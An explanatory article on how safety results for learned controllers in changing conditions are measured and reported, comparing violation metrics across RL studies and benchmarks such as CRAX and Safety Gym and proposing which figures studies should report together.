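# Reporting standards for comparing learned controllers in safety-critical systems under changing conditions

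## Learned controllers in changing conditions and why their results are hard to compare

A feedback controller is a rule that repeatedly turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. Adaptive cruise control, for example, measures the gap to the car ahead and adjusts the throttle and brakes. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the rule as $u_k = \pi(x_k, r_k)$. Here $x_k$ is the state of the system at time step $k$ (positions, speeds, temperatures), $r_k$ is an optional target to follow, and $u_k$ is the command. The next state depends on the current state, the command and outside disturbances such as wind. Machine learning researchers call $\pi$ a policy.

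An engineer who designs a controller in the traditional way starts from equations for the machine, picks a form for the control rule and proves something about how the machine will behave under it, for example that it settles back to its target after a small push. A learned controller comes wholly or partly from data. Often the method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. In one of Schoellig and colleagues' worked examples, a cart has to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. The program can push left, push right or do nothing, and the reward is highest when the pole stands still and upright with the cart in the middle of its track. The program needs no equations of motion, but it needs a great many attempts, and some of them go badly, partly because it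 sometimes picks random actions to find out what they do.

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, write that designed controllers come with stability proofs but tend to be cautious, while learned ones perform well but lack formal verification. How much the missing proof matters depends on the use. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call a system safety-critical when its failure would kill people, damage property or do other unacceptable harm. Passenger aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power plants are examples. In commercial aviation, developers must show that they meet strict safety constraints for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A few hundred simulated test runs give essentially no information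 about rates that low.

Conditions also change after training. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) had a small four-rotor aircraft learn to follow a vertical path close to the ground, then switched on a fan, a disturbance that was new to the aircraft and missing from its model. A safety policy built to withstand worst-case disturbances could then let the aircraft hit the ground, because the fan was outside the worst case the designers had assumed. A second version kept checking whether the disturbances it measured still fitted the model, and backed away from the region where they did not.

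### The decision problem, with and without change

Most of this research shares one mathematical frame, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. The aim is a policy that maximises expected accumulated reward,

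$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nothing in this formula keeps the machine out of trouble. A designer can subtract a penalty for dangerous behaviour from the reward, but then has to guess how many metres of progress one near-collision is worth. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. It adds a cost $c(s, a)$, which might be 1 on every step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise, and a cost limit $d$. The policy must now maximise reward subject to

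$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Both versions assume that the transition rule, the reward, the cost and the limit stay fixed. Most safe RL methods make this assumption, according to the survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026). The survey defines non-stationarity as a change in at least one of them from one task to the next. Even the limit can become unsuitable when conditions change. Tomashevskiy gives the example of a self-driving car whose 40-mile-per-hour cap, chosen from its test environment, is dangerously slow on a motorway and dangerously fast off-road.

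To model changing conditions, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give each task $\tau$ its own transition rule $p^{(\tau)}$, reward $r^{(\tau)}$, costs $C^{(\tau)}$ and limits $d^{(\tau)}$. The controller must earn as much reward as it can on the current task while keeping its expected costs within the limits on that task and on every task it has already trained on. Its reward on each earlier task may also fall at most a small tolerance $\epsilon$ below the best it achieved there. Their motivating example is a Mars rover whose parts wear out as it crosses unfamiliar ground. If the rover returns to terrain it has already crossed, it should not have to relearn how to avoid tipping over.

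Coursey and colleagues then narrow the problem: the changes are abrupt, the controller knows when each one happens, and the constraints hold on average. These are reasonable choices for a first study, and they are stated openly. But a controller that has to notice the change for itself faces a harder test, as does one whose machine degrades slowly, and a table of final scores looks the same in all of these cases. (Shifts come in several kinds, and a controller can cope with one and fail on another.)

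### Hard and soft constraints, during and after learning

A hard constraint must hold at every step. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write it as $s_t \in \mathcal{S}_c$ for all $t$, meaning that the state never leaves the permitted set. A soft constraint, such as the expected-cost limit above, only has to hold on average, so individual breaches are allowed. In *CRAX*, a collection of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) follow a common convention and call a policy safe when its average cost per episode (one run of the task from start to finish) stays below 25. If each step over a speed limit costs 1, a robot can exceed the limit for 24 steps in every episode and still count as safe.

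The chance constraint lies between the two and requires that the system avoid failure with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, consider such guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where a rare bump is tolerable, but much less so for driving, where deaths often occur in the rarest situations.

A system can satisfy a hard constraint now and still be certain to violate it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and traveling toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. For a vehicle at distance $D$ from the wall, with speed $v$ and maximum braking deceleration $b$, the safe states are those with $v^2 \le 2bD$, a smaller set than all states in which the vehicle is not touching the wall. A collision count doesn't show when the controller made a crash unavoidable,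 and it leaves out episodes that ended after that point but before impact.

It also matters when the constraint applies. Many soft-constraint methods accept violations during learning in order to get a policy that behaves well afterwards. This is harmless in a simulator, where a crash only means restarting, but Cao and colleagues object that it may be unacceptable on real equipment, because the program behaves unsafely while it learns to be safe. Fisac and colleagues' aircraft, by contrast, learned vertical flight on the real machine without ever crashing. Results for the finished policy alone don't show whether it was unsafe during training. Tomilin and colleagues therefore report violations during training separately from the final policy's cost, which they average over 128 test episodes.

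When conditions change in service, a learned controller has to adapt while operating, so learning and use are no longer clearly separate. The riskiest period may be right after the change, when the controller is still acting as if the old conditions held. For example, a car that takes too long to adapt to a new road surface may crash before it has finished adapting. Tomashevskiy therefore treats adaptation time as a separate safety constraint with its own upper bound.

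### Safety filters and conservative fallbacks

A safety filter, sometimes called a shield, sits between the learned controller and the machine. It checks each proposed action and replaces or alters any that look unsafe. In the simplest form that Cao and colleagues describe, a monitor computes a safety margin for the proposed action. If the margin exceeds a set minimum, the action goes through; otherwise the filter substitutes another. Other filters search for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Neither kind depends on how the primary controller works, so that controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before an automatic system that monitored for imminent ground collisions rolled the wings level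 and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A filter can fail at the same time as the controller, however, because its margin usually comes from a model of the machine that a shift can make wrong.

A conservative fallback is a simpler, more cautious rule, or a single action such as braking, that takes over when the learned controller should not be trusted. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) summarises the long-established Simplex design, in which engineers pair an unverified high-performance controller with a simple backup that they can verify, and the system switches to the backup as it nears an unsafe region. The handover can also be partial. One filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tracks how much room the vehicle would have left if it began braking now, and when that falls below a threshold, the filter mixes braking into the learned command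 at a fixed ratio. Systems also differ in when they hand control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay in backup until some release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the state is safe again. With the same learned controller and the same triggering events, a latched system can spend far more time in fallback than an unlatched one.

This complicates any claim of perfect safety. A robot that never moves will never collide with anything in a static room, but Hsu and colleagues remark that buyers may return it. They also note that a poorly built fallback gets used often, because the filter has to intervene early to keep an escape route available. A study may therefore truthfully report zero violations for a "learned controller" that was seldom in control, and readers could tell only from the fallback rate, the share of operation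 spent in fallback.

### Benchmarks, reporting protocols and safety cases

Three different instruments might make such results easier to compare, and they are easily confused. One is a benchmark, in which everyone runs their method on the same tasks and compares scores. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and compares seven safe RL methods on them, normally with ten separate training runs each. No method was best on every task. That result is meaningful within the benchmark because the tasks and counting rules were the same for all seven methods, but it does not carry over to an insulin pump or a warehouse robot that nobody can put into the simulator.

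A reporting protocol specifies what a study must disclose about its test, but not which test to run. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) comes close to providing one for robots that touch and push things. Its minimum list includes task success, constraint violations and their severity, efficiency, and variation across random seeds. Seeds are the numbers that start a program's random choices, so different seeds produce separate training runs. The list omits what changed during operation and how often a fallback took over. A study can comply fully with a protocol and still report that its controller performed terribly.

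A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that one system is acceptably safe for one use. It must state the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the roads, weather and hours of operation for an automated vehicle. Engineers of automated vehicles call these conditions the operational design domain. Benchmark scores and well-reported studies can serve as evidence in a safety case, but they can't replace it, because a controller with the best score on a shared test may still be unacceptable in a hospital.

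Schoellig and colleagues see a need for benchmarks and metrics that reflect deployment requirements. Better shared tests would help, but much of the published evidence comes from particular machines in particular places, and those results can be compared only if researchers disclose how they obtained them.

### Two invented studies that nobody can rank

In a hypothetical example, Study A reports that a learned controller had collisions in 2% of episodes. Study B reports that another had 0.4 violation steps per 1,000 steps, in episodes of 500 steps. Even if both studies mean the same thing by a violation and a collision can last for several steps, these results don't show which controller is safer, because Study B doesn't report how many episodes had a violation.

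Study B's rate is $0.4 \times 500 / 1{,}000 = 0.2$ violation steps per episode, which could mean one violation step in 20% of episodes or twenty in 1% of episodes.

| Per 1,000 episodes | Episodes with a violation | Violation steps |
|---|---|---|
| Study A | 20 | not reported |
| Study B, violations scattered | 200 | 200 |
| Study B, violations bunched | 10 | 200 |

B's share of affected episodes is ten times A's on the first reading and half of A's on the second. The share equals 0.2 divided by the average number of bad steps in an affected episode. That average can be anywhere from 1 to 500, so the share can be anywhere from 20% down to 0.04%. B does better than A on this measure only if its affected episodes average more than ten bad steps, and readers cannot work that out from the published rate. They also cannot convert A's figure into B's unit, because A did not record how long its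 collisions lasted.

Changing conditions make results even harder to compare. Suppose that in Study B the shift comes at step 400 of each episode and every violation follows it. The 0.2 violation steps per episode then fall within the last 100 steps, a rate of 2 per 1,000, which is five times the published figure. If the experimenters had moved the shift to step 250 and the controller had violated at the same rate afterwards, the published figure would have risen from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000 only because the controller spent more of each episode in the harder conditions.

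Published papers measure violations differently, sometimes under the same name. In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), the "violation rate" is the share of test episodes, 100 by default, that contain any violation. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), it is the share of training episodes that breach the constraints. *CSPO* (2026) uses "violation frequency" for the share of training epochs whose average cost exceeds the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an episode as safe only if every state in it meets every constraint, and also reports the largest single violation over 10,000 test episodes. Each definition is sensible for its own purpose, but the same controller can score very differently under each. A controller that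 broke its constraints throughout early training and never again would score zero on the first measure and badly on the second, while the third would exclude its early violations.

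## How three studies and the standard benchmarks count violations

The published numbers from three 2026 studies don't show which of their methods is safest, even though the studies should be easy to compare. Tomashevskiy, who also wrote the survey of safe RL in changing conditions, wrote all three. Each study tests a learned controller on merge-v0, a task in the driving simulator highway-env in which a car has to merge onto a highway among other vehicles. In each study, the traffic changes and a safety layer restrains the controller.

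### One merging task, three ways of counting

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, presents a safety filter called CPSS that works from a budget. The learned controller is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. The designer allows a total cost $B$ over an episode of $T$ steps. If the car has used up $C_t$ of it by step $t$, the filter accepts an action only if its estimated cost is at most

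$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t + \epsilon}\; g_t,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and $g_t$, a factor between 0 and 1, shrinks in dense or fast-changing traffic. Otherwise the filter picks the action with the lowest predicted risk. In the merging task, the cost measures closeness to other vehicles.

Suppose the budget is 10 for 100 steps. The allowance starts at 0.1 per step, and a car that uses up 5 in the first 20 steps has only 5/80, about 0.06, per step from then on. But a car that has used nothing by the last step may spend nearly the whole 10 on one action, unless $g_t$ lowers the threshold. An action can therefore pass the filter's test without being safe in any ordinary sense. (The proof that every action passes also assumes that an acceptable fallback always exists.)

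Tomashevskiy ran the same DQN with and without CPSS on four tasks (merging, highway driving, an intersection and a racetrack), each with stationary traffic and with mild, average and high levels of change. With CPSS, the average collision rate fell 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. In merging it fell from 0.1119 to 0.0120, but the results varied widely across the four traffic conditions. The merging rate fell from 0.1000 to 0.0005 with stationary traffic, but only from 0.0254 to 0.0198 under high change. The difference was small under high change because the car without CPSS crashed far less than it did in stationary traffic, so high change was evidently not harder for this controller. The published standard deviations don't help in judging whether such differences are noise, because nearly all of them are repeated unchanged in the tables for collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance,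 which are three different quantities.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) introduces LILAC+, which forecasts traffic conditions and tightens its limits on gaps, closing speed and time to collision before an expected change. The main measure is the number of evaluation steps with a violation. Under strong shifts, over 30 runs from 10 seeds, unconstrained RL averaged 165.10 such steps, a controller with fixed constraints 4.76 and LILAC+ 1.55. Their rewards were 177.56, 119.48 and 109.70. Fixed constraints therefore achieved 98% of LILAC+'s reduction in violation steps, and adapting them removed about three more steps but lowered the reward by 8%. LILAC+'s detector also reads the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do.

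The third method, ASASC-NS, compares the size of a forecast change with changes from which the controller has recovered safely before. If the forecast change is too large, it tightens the filter, penalises risky actions in the reward, or does both. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with traffic that switched to a different regime with probability 0.5 at every step. Each DQN trained for 20,000 steps, with 10 seeds per version. The study has three safety measures:

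- EarlyViol is the share of violation steps in the 1,000 steps after a switch, averaged over all switches.
- TailViol is the same share for the period from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch.
- PeakRisk is the highest share in any 1,000 consecutive steps.

| Version | EarlyViol | PeakRisk | TailViol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 0.0690 | 0.0840 | 0.0698 |
| Reward penalty only | 0.0560 | 0.0415 | 0.0598 |
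| Filter only | 0.0510 | 0.0335 | 0.0308 |
| Both | 0.0440 | 0.0535 | 0.0402 |

The combined version is best on EarlyViol and the filter alone is best on the other two, so the ranking depends on the measure. Measuring safety around each change is a good idea, but the traffic here switches every second step on average, so each 1,000-step window contains about 500 switches. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows can contain further switches. With so many, almost every step belongs to some "early" window, while the "tail" windows leave out only the first 3,000 steps. The difference between EarlyViol and TailViol therefore mostly reflects how far training has progressed and has little to do with time since a change.

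The paper's numbers also conflict with its definitions, unless Tomashevskiy computed the two measures in some way the paper leaves out. EarlyViol is an average over windows of 1,000 steps, and PeakRisk is the maximum over all such windows, so PeakRisk can't be smaller than EarlyViol. Yet it is smaller in two of the four rows (0.0415 against 0.0560, and 0.0335 against 0.0510).

### Why the three methods cannot be ranked

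| | CPSS | LILAC+ | ASASC-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | merging and three others | merging | merging |
| Change | four levels of traffic change | strong shifts in traffic and sensor noise | random switch, probability 0.5 per step |
| Baselines | same DQN, no filter | unconstrained RL; fixed constraints | plain DQN; two partial versions |
| Seeds | number not given | 10 | 10 |
| Safety measure | collision rate, unit not given | violation steps per evaluation, length not given | share of violation steps in windows |
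| Merging result, unprotected and protected | 0.1119 and 0.0120 | 165.10 and 1.55 | 0.0690 and 0.0440 (EarlyViol) |
| Task reward | not given | 177.56 and 109.70 | not given |
| Fallback rate | not given | not given | not given |

CPSS's collision rate of 0.0120 can't be compared directly with ASASC-NS's 0.0440, partly because the CPSS study doesn't give the rate's unit. If the rate is per episode, the car crashed in about 1 drive in 80. If it is per step, a drive of 100 steps would contain more than one collision step on average. Knowing the unit would not be enough, because ASASC-NS also counts other kinds of event, including gaps that are too small and times to collision that are too short.

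The ASASC-NS violation figures appear to come from training, while the DQN was still learning, whereas LILAC+'s come from evaluation. LILAC+ had 1.55 violation steps, but its evaluation length is not published. Unconstrained RL averaged 165.10 violation steps, so if all methods ran for equally long, the evaluation lasted at least 166 steps. LILAC+'s violation rate is then at most 1.55/166, or 0.9%, well below the 4.4% of ASASC-NS. A fair comparison would need ASASC-NS's violation rate after training, with the same thresholds and traffic changes as LILAC+.

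Measuring each method against its own unprotected baseline avoids the difference in units, but the resulting percentages would be comparable only if all three studies had run the same baseline under the same changes. In merging, LILAC+ removes 99% of violations, CPSS 89% of collisions and ASASC-NS 36% of violations in its early windows. These reductions depend on how badly the baseline does. With the same filter and task, CPSS removes 99.5% of collisions in stationary traffic and 22% under high change.

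Readers also can't tell how much the safety measures reduced usefulness, except for LILAC+. In the CPSS study, Tomashevskiy proves that the filter changes expected discounted reward by at most $\eta \Delta_r / (1-\gamma)$, where $\eta$ is an upper limit on the probability that the filter intervenes at a step, and $\Delta_r$ is the most that one intervention can change that step's reward. The paper gives no measured value for $\eta$, so readers can't use the bound. A second safety measure in the paper moved in the opposite direction from the first. In all four tasks of the main comparison, the car's minimum distance to other vehicles or unsafe boundaries was smaller with CPSS than without it. Tomashevskiy takes this as a sign that the filter isn't excessively cautious. That may be right, but someone who regarded separation as the safety requirement would conclude that CPSS made the car less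 safe.

### How the shared benchmarks count

A shared benchmark avoids many of these problems because everyone uses the same unit. In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with an announcement (*Safety Gym*, 2019) that stressed avoiding serious mistakes while learning. The accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the field had no agreed way to compare methods. Some researchers looked at learning curves and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes in cost, while others counted every entry into a forbidden state during training. Ray and colleagues recommended three measures: the final policy's reward, whether that policy satisfies the constraints, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. They wanted the cost rate to cover everything the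 robot did, not just its behaviour in separate tests.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed with a larger collection, which Tomilin and colleagues describe as the most widely used for safe RL with continuous control. Their own benchmark, CRAX, reuses some of its tasks but makes several of them harder, for instance with denser hazards. Scores on Point Goal, in which a simple robot moves between targets while avoiding hazards, are therefore not comparable between the two benchmarks.

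Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, divide each method's cost by that of TRPO, an RL method that ignores costs:

$$\text{normalised cost} = \frac{\text{cost of the method}}{\text{cost of TRPO}}.$$

A score of 0.3 means that a method incurred 30% of TRPO's cost. This puts very different tasks on one scale, but the score can improve because TRPO got worse. Zhao and colleagues replaced eight stationary hazards with eight "ghosts" that move towards the robot. TRPO's raw cost rose with every robot, and on the task they examined in detail, most of the safe methods scored better than before. They conclude that these methods are resilient to harder constraints, but that does not follow from the ratio alone. If TRPO's cost rises from 10 to 20 and a safe method's rises from 4 to 6, the safe method's normalised cost falls from 0.4 to 0.3, although it incurs 50% more cost. Papers therefore have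 to report the raw costs next to the ratio.

CRAX, from June 2026, instead passes a method on a task if its average cost per episode meets the pass mark of 25. A method scores a "win" on a task if it has the highest reward among the methods that pass, and its "safe%" is the share of tasks on which it passes. The results for the easiest level of Point Circle show how much these scores depend on the pass mark. In this task, the robot earns reward for circling at a set distance from a centre point and incurs cost for leaving the permitted area.

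| Method | How it treats cost | Reward | Cost | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 127.0 | 45.0 | no |
| PPOSauté | shows the controller its remaining budget | 120.2 | 46.0 | no |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 114.5 | 24.7 | yes |
| PPOCost | subtracts cost from reward | 103.8 | 11.9 | yes |
| P3O | increases a penalty while over the limit | 96.7 | 29.0 | no |
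| PPOPID | adjusts the penalty by a feedback rule | 90.5 | 21.8 | yes |
| PPOLag | adjusts the penalty gradually | 89.9 | 25.3 | no |
| FOCOPS | restricts each change to the policy | 88.7 | 32.5 | no |

PPO has the highest reward and PPOCost the lowest cost, but CRPO is named the winner. PPOCost earned 91% of CRPO's reward at less than half its cost (11.9 versus 24.7), but this difference in cost doesn't affect the result because both values are classed as "safe".

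The opposite happens close to the limit. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and failed, while PPOLag earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9 and won. The 0.2 difference in cost is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence intervals on this task extend about 5% on either side of the average, or more than 1 for a cost of 25.

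Across the 24 combinations of task and level, P3O had the most wins (8) and passed 71% of the time, while PPOLag passed 96% of the time but won only twice. PPO, which does not account for cost, also won twice, because the limit on those two tasks was too loose to constrain it. One of P3O's wins came on the hardest level of Spider Lift, in which a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. P3O won that level with a reward of 0.1, while the other methods that passed earned 0.0 and PPO, which did not pass, earned 15.6.

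The same limit can also be stricter on longer tasks. Episodes in CRAX last from 200 to 2,000 steps. If each violation step counts as 1 toward the limit, a limit of 25 allows violations in up to 12.5% of the steps on the shortest task and 1.25% on the longest. Tomilin and colleagues also tried limits of 15 and 35 with PPOLag. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it, so a comparison at one limit may not hold at another.

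CRAX defines its constraint with discounted costs but reports plain sums over the episode. With its discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of one at the start. If conditions changed halfway through a long episode, the violations that followed would add little to a discounted cost. The plain sum is the better choice here, and a study has to say which it used.

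### What an average below the limit can leave out

Violations during training don't count towards the pass mark. For four of the methods on the easiest levels, CRAX measures them as cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\, 0\big)\, dt,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ training steps, $d$ is the limit, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ mark the start and end of training. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by half the limit on average. Periods below the limit count as zero, so good behaviour late in training cannot cancel bad behaviour early on, as it can in Safety Gym's cost rate.

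P3O had the most wins, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle and two tasks where none of the four methods ever exceeded the cost limit. On Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated human figure has to run without exceeding a set speed, P3O's cost exceeded the cost limit by more than 100% on average over training. All four methods were below the cost limit at the end of training.

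An average cost also doesn't distinguish one long violation from many short ones. Suppose two robots each spend 24 steps of every 1,000-step episode in a forbidden area. One enters 24 times for a single step and the other stays inside for 24 steps in a row. Both have a cost of 24 and pass. Expected Maximum Consecutive Cost steps (EMCC) separates them. For each episode, one finds the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost above zero, and then averages these lengths over episodes:

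$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\{\ell : c_t > 0,\ c_{t+1} > 0,\ \dots,\ c_{t+\ell-1} > 0 \text{ for some } t\}\Big].$$

The first robot has an EMCC of 1 and the second an EMCC of 24. The measure isn't enough by itself, because a robot that violates its constraint on every second step also has an EMCC of 1. It also has to be converted into seconds, because the length of a control step varies between robots. In CRAX, a step lasts 0.008 seconds for the simple Point robot and 0.05 seconds for the six-legged one, so 24 steps can mean about 0.2 seconds or 1.2 seconds.

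Point Circle shows that long violations can matter in practice. Tomilin and colleagues plot an episode from the hardest level in which PPO circles outside the permitted area the whole time. PPO's average cost on that level was 99.4 over 1,000 steps, which suggests that each step outside adds about 0.1. At that rate, a robot could stay outside for almost 250 steps in a row, about a quarter of the episode, and still pass. The published averages don't show whether any of the passing methods did this.

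An average can also hide rare disasters. If a humanoid broke the speed limit throughout one of CRAX's 128 test episodes, at a cost of 1 per step for 2,000 steps, and never in the other 127, its average cost would be 15.6 and it would pass comfortably. Ray and colleagues mention a measure that would make the bad episode visible, the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share of the total. For the worst six episodes, about 5% of the total, it would be 333. PeakRisk, in the ASASC-NS study, similarly picks out the worst stretch of time within a run.

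Finally, a robot can keep its cost low by failing early. In CRAX, an episode ends when a walking robot's body leaves a permitted range of heights, which usually means that it has fallen. A robot that violates its constraint on 40% of steps and falls after 50 steps accumulates a cost of 20 and passes. At the same rate, staying up for 500 steps would have given it a cost of 200. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, five methods passed with costs between 1.1 and 1.6 and rewards of almost zero. Their robots may have fallen almost at once, stood still, or done something else useless, and readers can't tell which without the episode lengths. In one task, Walker Pathway, CRAX adds a cost for falling. For the other tasks, it would help to report the cost per step and the share of episodes that ended early.

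### Which numbers have to appear together

A study should define a violation precisely enough that someone else could count violations in the same recordings. The definition should include the threshold and how the cost grows with severity. The study should then report the number of steps with a violation, the number of episodes with at least one, and the total number of steps and episodes checked. It should give the cost limit next to the average cost and state whether that cost is discounted. It should also report a separate total for violations during training or adaptation.

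To show how the violations were distributed, a study should also report the longest unbroken violation, in seconds, and the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. When conditions change during the test, it should give the violation rate in a fixed period after each change, and the changes should be far enough apart for that rate to be meaningful. How fast reward or safety recovers afterwards is a separate measurement. The study should report task reward and episode length as well, because a robot that falls over or stays still can otherwise look very safe.

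An obvious objection to reporting many safety measures is that authors can choose which result to emphasise. With eight or ten measures, almost any method will be best on one, and that result can go into the abstract. The ASASC-NS abstract emphasises the short windows after changes, where the combined version leads. Tomashevskiy also states there that the filter alone does better on peak and tail risk, but another author could leave that out. A single official measure would prevent this kind of selection, but it would also reward methods that do well on it at the expense of everything it omits, as P3O's eight wins and high training violations suggest.

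A better answer is to fix the list of measures in advance. Each study would name its primary measure before the experiment and report the others whatever they show. Extra measures also let readers check the results against each other. Readers can see the contradiction between EarlyViol and PeakRisk only because Tomashevskiy published both, with their definitions.

Publishing the step-by-step record would make selective reporting even harder. For each step, the record would need to show the cost, whether a violation occurred, whether conditions had just changed, whether the filter intervened and whether the episode ended. Tomashevskiy already logs most of this for ASASC-NS. Readers could use such a record to calculate every measure in this section themselves, including any that a paper left out by oversight or by choice.

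## Five kinds of shift tested in a gridworld

A violation rate applies only to the change that the experimenters made. A car that copes with denser traffic may still fail when its camera slips out of alignment. Researchers often call a method robust to "distributional shift" or "non-stationarity" after testing it under one or two changes. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for stating what such a test covered. They also show in a small experiment that the ranking of learning methods can reverse when a different part of the system changes.

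### When the change happens and which part changes

Under this rule, a shift specification consists of an interaction regime and at least one changed component. The regime is the timing of the change relative to training, and there are three:

- The change lies between training and use. A robot learns in a simulator, for example, and then works in a real warehouse without learning any further.
- The change comes during operation, while the controller is still learning. A delivery robot might keep learning as its tyres wear down.
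- Both happen. A robot moves from the simulator to the warehouse, and its motors then weaken with use.

The components come from splitting one step of operation into its parts. These are the state, action, next state and reward of a Markov decision process, plus an observation $o$, which is what the controller measures of the state. The probability of the whole step is

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; \pi(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

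The factor $p(s)$ is a separate component only at the start of an episode, where it is written $p(s_0)$, because every later state results from the previous step. That leaves five components that can change.

| Component | Physical example | Change in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, $p(s_0)$ | A delivery robot begins its rounds at a different loading bay | The program starts on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom |
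| Observation, $p(o \mid s)$ | A knock leaves a camera pointing slightly to one side | The program's view shifts by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation, $\pi(a \mid s, o)$ | A cheaper chip rounds the controller's numbers more coarsely | The program rounds the values from which it picks an action |
| Transition dynamics, $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | Ice lengthens a car's braking distance | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still |
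| Reward, $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | A warehouse operator starts to value speed more and bumps less | Rewards for a move, an obstacle and the target go from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 |

Ordinary learning does not count as a shift, even though it changes the controller's actions and therefore the data it collects. Object movement is not necessarily a shift either. If obstacles have always moved one cell per step under a fixed rule, there is no shift, but a switch to two cells per step is one because it changes the transition dynamics.

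Some changes are harder to classify. When a weak motor carries out only part of each command, the fault changes what follows from the action, not the action itself, because $a$ stands for the action the controller chose. Wibowo and colleagues classify such faults as changed dynamics, but other researchers list disturbed actions separately. A study should therefore describe the physical change as well as name the component.

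### One change at a time

Wibowo and colleagues classified eleven published studies to illustrate the taxonomy. None of the eleven changed the observation or the policy implementation, but they were chosen as examples, and other studies may have done so. Wibowo and colleagues also found no earlier work that changed each of the five components in the same environment during operation, so they built an environment for this purpose.

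The gridworld has 30 by 30 cells, with ten obstacles and one target. At each step the program moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put. If it tries to move into an obstacle or off the grid, it stays where it is. It observes only a square of cells around its position.

The experiment used three learning methods. DQN, which also controlled Tomashevskiy's merging cars, stores past experience and keeps learning from it. PPO, the cost-blind comparison in CRAX, learns only from recent attempts. So does A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy alongside an estimate of how promising each state is. Each method trained for 250 episodes under fixed conditions. Then one component changed permanently, and learning continued for another 150 episodes. There were five independent runs of each combination of method and change, plus runs of each method without any change.

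The main result is a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1, which combines the success rates before and after the change with the speed of recovery.

| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

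DQN scores higher than PPO when the obstacles start to move (0.837 against 0.386) but lower when the view shifts by a cell (0.530 against 0.733). This reversal doesn't depend on the formula, because it also appears in the plain success rates after the change. With moving obstacles, DQN succeeds 80% of the time and PPO 46%, while with the shifted view the rates are 44% for DQN and 76% for PPO. Averaging over the five components would hide the reversal and make the methods look nearly interchangeable, with 0.65 for DQN, 0.62 for A2C and 0.60 for PPO.

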